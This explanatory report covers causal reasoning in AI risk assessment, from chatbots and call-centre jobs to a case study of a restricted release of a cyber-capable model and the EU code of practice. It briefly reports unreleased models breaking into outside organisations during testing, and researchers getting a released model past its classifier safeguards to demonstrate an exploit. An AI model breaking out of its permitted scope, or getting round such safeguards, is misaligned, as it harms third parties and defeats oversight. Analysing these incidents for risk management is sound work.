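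Some of the explanations also overlap. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software helps people communicate across languages. If so, AI could destroy a call-centre job in Germany and create one in the Philippines. Politics may have the opposite effect. Punongbayan notes that American proposals to discourage offshoring could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines before any new rule takes effect. The resulting slowdown would look like an effect of automation.

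Even a clear gain in productivity does not determine whether employment rises or falls. Punongbayan cites research in which AI assistance helped customer support staff resolve 15% more issues per hour. A firm handling the same number of issues would then need 1/1.15, or 87%, of its previous staff. If the lower cost brought in 15% more work, the firm would need as many staff as before.

### Seeing and intervening

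Cost-cutting can lead a firm both to buy a chatbot and to cut jobs. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and it makes two things move together even if neither affects the other. The call-centre operator TP, for example, aims to save €150–170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with other cost reductions. Comparing jobs at TP with jobs at a firm that has no chatbot would mix the effect of AI with the effect of the other cost reductions.

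In an invented example, half of 1,000 firms are cutting costs, and 80% of those firms adopt a chatbot, compared with 20% of the others.

| Type of firm | Firms | Share that cut jobs | Firms that cut jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting costs, chatbot | 400 | 0.6 | 240 |
| Cutting costs, no chatbot | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Not cutting costs, chatbot | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Not cutting costs, no chatbot | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |

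Altogether, 260 of the 500 firms with a chatbot cut jobs (0.52), compared with 90 of the 500 without one (0.18), a gap of 0.34. But within each kind of firm, having a chatbot raises the probability of job cuts by only 0.10. Most of the gap exists because firms with chatbots are mostly cost-cutters.

Let X mean that a firm has a chatbot and Y that it cuts jobs. P(Y given X) is the share that cut jobs among firms that chose a chatbot. P(Y given do X) is the share of all firms that would cut jobs if somebody gave every firm a chatbot, whether or not it would have chosen one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" to distinguish the two.

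P(Y given X) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

P(Y given do X) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

The two calculations differ only in the weight given to cost-cutters, which is 80% for seeing (their share of firms that choose a chatbot) and 50% for intervening (their share of all firms). For firms without a chatbot, the same method gives 0.18 for seeing and 0.30 for intervening. The causal effect is the difference between the intervening figures with and without a chatbot, 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

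The figure of 0.52 is still useful to an investor who knows only that a firm has bought a chatbot, because it is the probability of job cuts at such a firm. A government deciding whether to subsidise chatbots needs the figures of 0.40 and 0.30 instead.

Analysts can make this correction only if they know which firms are cutting costs and have not missed another common cause. An experimenter avoids the problem by deciding at random who gets the AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment, which the Chinese company Alibaba ran with 647 customer service workers in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised an AI system that handled simple chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The AI made chats shorter on average, but customers gave much lower ratings to the kind of chats it took over.

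This is good evidence that the AI changed the work. It gives no estimate of how many workers Alibaba would hire, and the company gave the system to everyone the day after the trial ended. To measure an effect on employment in the same way, researchers would have to assign AI at random to whole companies. That is rarely possible, so they have had to look for substitutes for random assignment.

### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

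One substitute is to compare occupations whose tasks AI can do with occupations whose tasks it cannot. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this with American payroll records from the company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more go, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Customer service fits this pattern. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that employment of older customer service workers held steady or grew.

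Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive, not causal. The gap kept widening well after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms, which both support an AI effect. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, which both weaken the case. Jonas, Echo and colleagues, in *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, also mention falling birth rates and changes in what students choose to study as influences on young workers.

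Researchers disagree more sharply about job postings. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) argues that if AI were affecting postings, those for jobs exposed to AI and those for unexposed jobs should move together before ChatGPT's release and then diverge. Instead, postings for exposed jobs had begun to fall behind before 2022, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. Postings for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations also fell roughly in parallel.

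Dodini and Smith, economists at the Dallas branch of the same central bank, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, using the same source of postings and an exposure measure from the same company, Anthropic. They found that by early 2025, postings in Texas had fallen by about 8% for occupations with 10 percentage points more automatable tasks. Results for the whole country were similar, so the choice of Texas doesn't explain the difference.

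Part of the explanation is probably that Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry. Their estimate therefore excludes the effect of a slump that hits all jobs in an industry such as technology. It could still include the effect of anything else that made firms cut back on office jobs in particular. Choosing a comparison means judging which confounders matter, and here that choice was enough to change the result.

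Broad totals are even less informative about call centres. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) concludes that AI was not even a modest driver of the overall slowdown in American job postings. But the note uses totals for firms and industries, which it acknowledges could hide a large fall in some occupations if firms advertised other jobs instead.

### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

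An occupation is exposed if AI could do much of its work, whether or not a particular employer uses AI. To find out who used it, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Customer support was one of the 11 occupations they studied.

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was also falling in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. These findings are the most direct evidence against a large early effect on customer support. They are also a reason for caution about attributing the decline in the Stanford figures to AI, since the same kind of decline appeared at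 workplaces that didn't encourage chatbot use.

Other research points the other way. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms adopting AI, mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors. The researchers identified adopters from job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard question how well this method captures the use of everyday tools like chatbots.

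Their own comparison depends on the assumption that adopters and non-adopters would otherwise have developed alike. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show that this assumption can fail badly. They studied 5,414 large firms, some of which bought GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. They found that, relative to non-adopters, adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1% after November 2022, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. A reader could conclude from the first result that AI destroys jobs and from the second that it creates them. Both results arose because the adopters had hired unusually heavily in 2021, before Copilot was on sale to companies.

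### A natural experiment with programmers

Raymond and Dillon used the dates of firms' contract reviews as something close to a random assignment. All the firms already paid GitHub to store and manage their code, and their contracts included scheduled reviews. These reviews brought together the legal, security and purchasing staff who must approve new software at a large company, which made them an easy time to buy Copilot. GitHub and its customers had set the dates before Copilot's launch in January 2023, so a firm's review date had little to do with its hiring plans.

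A year after their review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for review. They also hired 7.6% fewer technical workers, with the drop mainly in junior jobs that consist largely of coding, but they did not lose more of their existing staff.

The review did not lead most of the reviewed firms to buy Copilot, so its effect on hiring at the firms that did buy because of it must be larger than the average across all reviewed firms. To estimate that larger effect, Raymond and Dillon divide the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption. In logarithms, this is −0.079 / 0.193 = −0.41, or 34% fewer hires a month. Their quarterly version gives a fall of 29%, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%. The evidence that hiring fell is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the fall.

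The division is valid only if reviews affected hiring solely through Copilot. That assumption would fail if, for instance, reviews coincided with annual budget cuts. To check it, Raymond and Dillon showed that reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and that reviews after the launch had no effect on accountant hiring. Firms with early reviews were larger, but controlling for size hardly changed the results.

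The 29% figure concerns programmers at large firms, so it is unsuitable for a map of effects on call centres. The data end in June 2025, before coding agents such as Claude Code had versions for large companies. One of the two researchers works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The effect on the whole economy could be smaller if the people not hired found work elsewhere, or larger if firms that adopted AI took business from competitors that then hired less.

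The design would transfer to call centres better than the number would. Call centres also rent software under contracts with fixed review dates, and many suppliers now sell chatbots as an add-on. A researcher could compare call centres whose review came early with those still waiting for theirs. No one seems to have done this yet. Such a study should measure hiring as well as layoffs, because *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects on the American economy may appear as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment. Call centres have high staff turnover, so they can shrink quickly just by not replacing people who leave.

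For now, it is reasonable to attribute some of the 5.3% fall to chatbots, but not all of it.

### Two readings of a cross-impact judgement

A cross-impact matrix for the release of a customer service model might include the question "If a firm adopts a chatbot, how likely is it to cut jobs?" One expert pictures the firms that have adopted a chatbot and answers 0.52. Another pictures giving a chatbot to a typical firm and answers 0.40. Both know the industry perfectly, but they have answered different questions, so the average of their answers, 0.46, is not correct for either question.

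Checking for coherence will not reveal the problem. Half of the firms have a chatbot and 35% cut jobs, and both sets of figures fit:

- Seeing: 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.35
- Intervening: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35

The difference appears when someone uses the matrix to test a policy. If a developer makes its chatbot free and every firm adopts it, the share of firms cutting jobs rises from 35% to 52% under the predictive figures, but to 40% under the causal ones. A developer using the predictive figures would overestimate the increase more than threefold, even though every number in the matrix accurately described the industry.

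*Risk assessment at AGI companies* describes cross-impact analysis as using expert forecasts of "correlations between events", and reserves causal relationships for causal mapping. Gordon's procedure doesn't fit that description well, because its policy tests make sense only if its numbers represent causal effects.

In Gordon's chemical industry example, declining returns encourage computer-based research, which in turn makes declining returns less likely. This also suggests a causal reading, because a correlation would have the same sign in both directions. But his arithmetic checks use the ordinary rules for conditional probabilities, which apply to predictions, so his method mixes the causal and predictive readings.

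Koessler and Schuett are right in a narrower sense. An expert who has only seen events happen together may well report a correlation, however the question is worded. Collecting opinions also does not establish an effect, as Ross warned about simulated panels.

### Why drawing an arrow does not help

The ambiguity between correlation and cause can remain in a causal map. Its arrows mean causes by definition, but the person drawing it can put an arrow wherever two things occur together, and the data may not show that the arrow is wrong.

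In the example of the 1,000 firms, cost-cutting leads firms to adopt chatbots. Someone else might believe that firms buy a chatbot first, notice how much they could save and then start cutting costs. She would draw the arrow from chatbot to cost-cutting. A Bayesian network with her arrow reproduces all four rows of the table exactly, because reversing the arrow doesn't change how often chatbots and cost-cutting occur together.

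But the causal effect is different if chatbots cause the cost-cutting and no other factor is involved, because the resulting job cuts are then part of the chatbots' effect. That effect is the whole gap of 0.34, and adjusting for cost-cutting would wrongly reduce the estimate to 0.10. No amount of data on how many firms do each of these things can show which map is right. Dates could help, by showing whether the firms announced their savings programmes before or after they began looking at chatbots.

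### Asking for effects and recording the evidence

A team can avoid much of this by describing an intervention in the question. It might ask, "If all of these firms, as they are today, received a chatbot next month, how many in 100 would cut call-centre jobs within a year? How many would do so if none of them could have one?" The difference between the two answers is the chatbot's effect.

The intervention should also be one the developer can make. The developer controls whether to release a model, not whether firms adopt a chatbot, and without the release many firms would buy a rival's. If the release raises the share of firms with any chatbot from 50% to 60%, job cuts rise by that 0.1 increase times the 0.10 effect of having a chatbot, or one percentage point. Raymond and Dillon's estimates of 7.6% for the effect of an opportunity to buy Copilot and 29% for the effect of having it differ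 for the same reason.

Before experts fill in a cell, the team can ask them what might make a firm both adopt a chatbot and cut call-centre jobs. If they mention cost-cutting, it needs its own entry in the matrix or on the map, with effects on both chatbots and jobs. The experts can then judge the chatbot's additional effect on jobs at a firm that is cutting costs and at one that isn't. They may still miss a common cause, but a reader can see which ones they considered.

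Each arrow should also come with its evidence and a result that would count against it. For call centres, part of the record might look like this:

| Arrow | Best evidence now | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots shorten chats | Randomised trial at Alibaba, with a 2024 system | New trials in which staff save no time |
| Time saved reduces hiring | Natural experiment, but with programmers | Call centres with early contract reviews hire as many people as those still waiting |
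| Better translation moves work abroad | A rise in exports on eBay after it introduced automatic translation | Firms that adopt translation tools move no more work abroad than similar firms |

Such a record keeps readers from treating strong evidence for one link as evidence for the next. The Alibaba trial, for example, supports only the top row.

A result can refute a causal claim only if it is precise enough. An estimate that ranges from a 61% fall to a 9% rise is compatible with almost any belief about hiring. A team might agree to remove the arrow from "chatbots" to "less customer support work" if a study rules out a fall of more than 2% in hours worked within two years. The Danish study already meets that standard for the period up to the end of 2024. A team that keeps the arrow would have to explain why it expects newer chatbots, or other countries, to be different.

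## The release of Claude Mythos Preview as a mapped decision

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide who should be able to use Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Nobody could test the effects of a public release beforehand. But the company published its reasons, which contain enough claims about how one factor affects another to build a small CIB matrix.

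### The April decision

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that partners use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes Glasswing as a differential access programme, which gives selected defenders a capability before everyone else.

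Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker also needs an exploit, which is a way of using a flaw to do something the software should not allow. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview could produce them reliably.

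Outside testers found a similar jump. An early version completed a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours, although the simulation had no active defenders. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier models, whose cyber capabilities were already improving quickly.

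Anthropic argued that the same skills would help attackers if everyone had the model, and that other companies would soon build similar ones. Restricting access would give defenders time to repair important software first.

### The general release in June

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its new safeguards, which it had been working on for months, as robust enough.

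Fable 5 is a version of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Its main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects either, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity restrictions.

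As evidence for the safeguards, Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of attempts by outside researchers to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. None succeeded, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The June release only partly reversed the April decision, since it gave the public most of the model's capabilities but kept its full hacking capabilities restricted to the partners.

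### Links in the published assessments

In its section on the release decision, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers four catastrophic risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that greatly accelerates research. Anthropic rated each risk separately and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

Cyberattacks by outsiders are not among the four risks. According to a footnote, the restriction did not follow from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. If Anthropic had considered only those four risks, it would have had little reason to withhold the model from the public.

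Other parts of the system card do show how one consequence leads to another. Anthropic explains, for example, that people give a more capable model harder tasks and supervise it less closely, so its rare failures can do more damage even if it misbehaves less often. In a technical post, Anthropic also warns that disclosing more flaws could lead to more attacks before software makers can issue patches.

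These consequence chains are written in prose, and Anthropic does not seem to have published a matrix or causal map that combines them, or a test of whether its decision would change if one link were different. The announcement and system card also don't contain estimates of expected damage like SaferAI's. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts in AI and security about what the field needs. Its priorities include frameworks that connect AI capabilities to their effects on security and society.

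### An illustrative map

The following matrix is an illustration, with invented scores that Anthropic neither supplied nor used. It has four descriptors:

- Access to the model is restricted or general.
- An equivalent rival model is absent or available.
- Patching is fast or slow.
- Attacks are contained or widespread.

The developer controls access and competitors determine whether there is a rival, so the matrix treats both as external inputs. Patching and attacks depend on these inputs and on each other.

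| If this holds | Fast patching | Contained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | +2 | +1 |
| General access | −2 | −1 |
| Rival absent | 0 | +1 |
| Rival available | 0 | −2 |
| Fast patching | | +2 |
| Slow patching | | −2 |
| Contained attacks | 0 | |
| Widespread attacks | +1 | |

Slow patching and widespread attacks receive the same scores with the opposite sign. The −2 for general access reflects the view that a flood of bug reports and emergencies would overwhelm the people who write patches. The +1 in the last row is based on the assumption that companies fix their systems sooner when they see others under attack.

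For a consistent outcome, the total must be at least 0 for fast patching or contained attacks, and at most 0 for their opposites. Each combination of access and rival has exactly one consistent outcome:

| Access | Rival | Total for fast patching | Total for contained attacks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Absent | +2 | 1 + 1 + 2 = +4 | Fast patching, contained attacks |
| Restricted | Available | +2 | 1 − 2 + 2 = +1 | Fast patching, contained attacks |
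| General | Absent | −2 + 1 = −1 | −1 + 1 − 2 = −2 | Slow patching, widespread attacks |
| General | Available | −2 + 1 = −1 | −1 − 2 − 2 = −5 | Slow patching, widespread attacks |

On these scores, Anthropic was right to restrict the model whether or not a rival existed. But with a rival, the total score for attacks staying contained is only +1. If the experts had scored the rival −3 instead of −2, the total would be 0, and widespread attacks would be as consistent as contained ones.

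### Changing one judgement

Someone might object to the −2 for general access, because a general release would let many more people find and repair flaws, which could speed up patching. Suppose the experts change that score to +2 and leave everything else alone.

| Access | Rival | Total for fast patching | Total for contained attacks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Absent | +2 | −1 + 1 + 2 = +2 | Fast patching, contained attacks |
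| General | Available | 2 + 1 = +3 | −1 − 2 + 2 = −1 | Fast patching, widespread attacks |

Attacks are now contained after a general release unless a rival exists. Without a rival, restricting the model no longer changes either outcome. A score of 0 from the experts would give the same outcomes as +2. The choice therefore depends on whether a general release would slow patching at all.

The matrix cannot answer that question because it needs the answer as an input. But Anthropic can use the matrix to decide which question to spend money on. Before April, the company could have asked open-source maintainers how many extra reports they could handle, or given a few dozen of them the model and measured how quickly they fixed problems.

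The case with a rival also exposes a weakness in CIB. After the change, restriction prevents widespread attacks only when a rival is available. One would expect the reverse, because an attacker who can get an equivalent model elsewhere has little need for this one. CIB scores factors in pairs, so it cannot make the effect of access on attacks depend on whether a rival exists, and restricted access adds the same +1 in both cases. If access had no direct effect on attacks once a rival existed, the total would be −2 + 2 = 0 under either policy, and the developer's choice would make no difference.

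### What happened to the patches

Anthropic announced in a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

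Open-source projects had a harder time. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself:

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, almost all by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows include unchecked flaws, because some maintainers asked to see them immediately. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a known patch. Many reports were recent, and the usual deadline is 90 days, so the share was bound to rise. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

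Given these figures, the matrix's +2 for restricted access's contribution to fast patching may also be wrong. If the partners find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, the score might be −2 for open-source software, and patching would be slow even under restricted access. The total for contained attacks would then fall from +1 to −3 with a rival. Without a rival, it would be 0, so attacks might or might not be contained.

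The label "fast patching" is part of the trouble because it is ambiguous. More flaws were fixed each month than before, but the backlog of known, unfixed flaws also grew. An expert who thinks of the first change will score it positively, and one who thinks of the second may score it negatively. A better descriptor would be the share of serious flaws that organisations have fixed on their own machines within 30 days of disclosure. Installation matters because an attacker can study a published patch to learn what the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Mythos Preview could do this without help, starting from little more than a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it.

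The best evidence on the disputed score for general access comes from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available. Companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This supports the view that wide access speeds up patching, at least when companies repair their own code. It is poor evidence about volunteers, who have to deal with reports from strangers. Opus 4.7 was also worse at building exploits, so its release helped attackers less than a general release of Mythos Preview would have.

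CyberScoop reported a gloomier outside assessment, in which three security organisations jointly concluded that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm many organisations in the near term. This is a forecast, and it doesn't separate the effects of restricted access from those of general access. A more useful matrix would have separate descriptors for patching by companies and patching by volunteers, because general access might well have a positive score for companies and a negative one for volunteers.

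### How much did Mythos itself contribute?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. The research organisation combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

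The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also given out up to $100 million in credits, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Spending therefore confounds the comparison, much as cost-cutting did for chatbots and jobs.

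The curl project, which maintains a widely used code library, had already scanned its code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl is an unusually hard test because so many people have examined its code. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in judging which flaws were real and serious. That could still save maintainers a lot of time.

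If this is right, faster patching was partly due to the money rather than the model. Defenders outside Glasswing also lost less than it seemed, since they could search for flaws with public models. The restriction mainly withheld the ability to build exploits, which is more useful to attackers than to defenders. This strengthens the case for the April decision but weakens the claim that defenders needed Mythos Preview in particular.

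### Was there already a rival?

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On newer tests, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend rather than seven.

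So in June 2026 an available rival model arguably matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5 launched is weak evidence about what would happen with a model better at exploiting flaws. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also vetting who could use its models for advanced security work.

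A seven-month lead over the trend implies that a typical leading model would match the April version by about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 across the whole interval. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that models with downloadable weights lag the leaders by 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill.

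Anthropic's case for restricting the model depends on this sequence, because patches that defenders install before a rival appears still protect them afterwards. The matrix treats "rival absent" and "rival available" as separate situations, so a year of successful patching in one has no effect on the other. A version with time steps could carry forward both the flaws that organisations had fixed and the backlog of unfixed ones.

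### Safeguards and the government

The matrix includes only restricted and general access, but in June Anthropic chose something in between. One could represent this by setting the direct effect on attacks to 0, halfway between +1 and −1. Fast patching could keep its original +2, because Glasswing continued. Without a rival, the total for contained attacks is 0 + 1 + 2 = +3. With a rival, it is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, which allows either outcome. The judgement to examine would then be how strong the safeguards are. If they worked as well as restriction, the direct effect would rise to +1 and attacks would stay contained, but if attackers routinely got past them, it would fall to −1 and attacks would spread.

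Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the American use of export controls on AI. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the defenders who used Mythos 5.

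The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including some much weaker than Fable 5. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's findings can repeat the test. Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often.

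The matrix has no descriptor for government action, and only the developer sets access. In this case, the release led to a bypass, which led to an order that took a tool away from defenders. To include that chain, the matrix would need a government descriptor, and access would have to change in response to events. An assessor in April could reasonably have added the descriptor, since Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials, but predicting a shutdown of both models within three days would have been much harder.

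### Who gets access

"Restricted" also doesn't specify which organisations get access, and a different set of 200 could lead to very different patching. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of those it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many users with few accounts. A small hospital benefits if its suppliers fix their products and it installs the updates, but it gets no help with its own software.

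Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Some partners sell security products, so early access may also give them an advantage over competitors. A matrix could have separate patching descriptors for partners and everyone else, because a combined descriptor could hide one group's delays behind the other's gains. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

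Restriction can also fail. *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm SingerLewak, mentions a reported case of unauthorised access through an outside vendor. As of 29 April, Anthropic had not named the vendor or described how the access happened. If such cases were common, the +1 that restriction contributes to contained attacks would be too high.

Since then Anthropic has added more options. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but could not instruct the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that someone who receives only a list of patches has little opportunity to misuse the model behind it. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals. An assessor who compared only restricted and general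 access in April would have missed these later options.

### The benefits forgone

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and the April decision withheld all of its abilities because some were dangerous. The lost benefit is hard to measure, but reports from early users of Fable 5 give an idea of it. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took one day to make a change to Stripe's code that would have taken a team more than two months. This is a customer's story in a product announcement, so it probably shows the model at its best.

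The June safeguards reduced that downside for most people. On average, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them, but some users were affected much more than others. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model, so a biologist might have gained little from the release. Anthropic accepted this to release the model sooner, and planned to give some biomedical researchers access without those restrictions.

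A fifth descriptor could represent everyday benefits, which are high under general access and low under restricted access. It would not affect patching or attacks, so their totals would stay the same. Under the original scores, a developer would have to choose between contained attacks with low benefits and widespread attacks with high benefits. Both outcomes are consistent, and CIB has no rule for deciding how much extra risk the benefits justify.

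If general access speeds up patching instead, and no rival exists, the dilemma disappears, because attacks are contained either way and only a general release brings high benefits. The disputed score therefore matters even more once the map includes benefits, because it determines whether Anthropic helped prevent attacks by giving them up.

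## The EU code of practice and the place of consequence maps in risk management

The European Union's code of practice sets out a full cycle of risk management for the most advanced models, from identifying risks to monitoring them after release. Consequence maps could help at most stages of this cycle, although the code doesn't require them. A developer that follows the code has to assess the risk of cyberattacks by outsiders for every model the code covers. Anthropic did not include this risk among the four catastrophic risks it rated before it restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

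### Who has to comply

The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of such models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5–15 providers would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

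The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission published the code a few weeks earlier as a voluntary way to show compliance. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code would restrict innovation. The Act still applies to Meta, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers outside the code have to demonstrate compliance by other means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

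Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the office prefers to hold technical discussions with providers before using its new powers.

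The first test concerns unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into outside organisations during testing in the summer of 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that formal proceedings could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, but some lawyers doubt it because the Act exempts research.

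A map that starts with a model's release would have left out these incidents, whoever is right about the law. Signatories of the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development.

### Matching methods to stages

| Stage in the code | What signatories do | Method that suits it | What the method leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | List the systemic risks, always including four | Futures wheel | Which consequences count as systemic |
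| Scenarios | Describe how each risk could materialise | Cross-impact balance | How likely each scenario is |
| Modelling and estimation | Trace the pathways, then estimate probability and severity | Bayesian network | Feedback loops and harms that nobody can count |
| Acceptance | Compare the risks with criteria the developer has set | None by itself | How much harm is tolerable |
| Monitoring | Gather evidence after release | Indicators for each arrow on the map | Harms that nobody put on the map |

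The code's measures on modelling and estimation mention none of these methods. The measures call for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and leave the choice to the developer.

In a hypothetical example of how the methods could work together, a developer plans to release a model that can hold a phone conversation in anybody's voice.

### Identifying the risks

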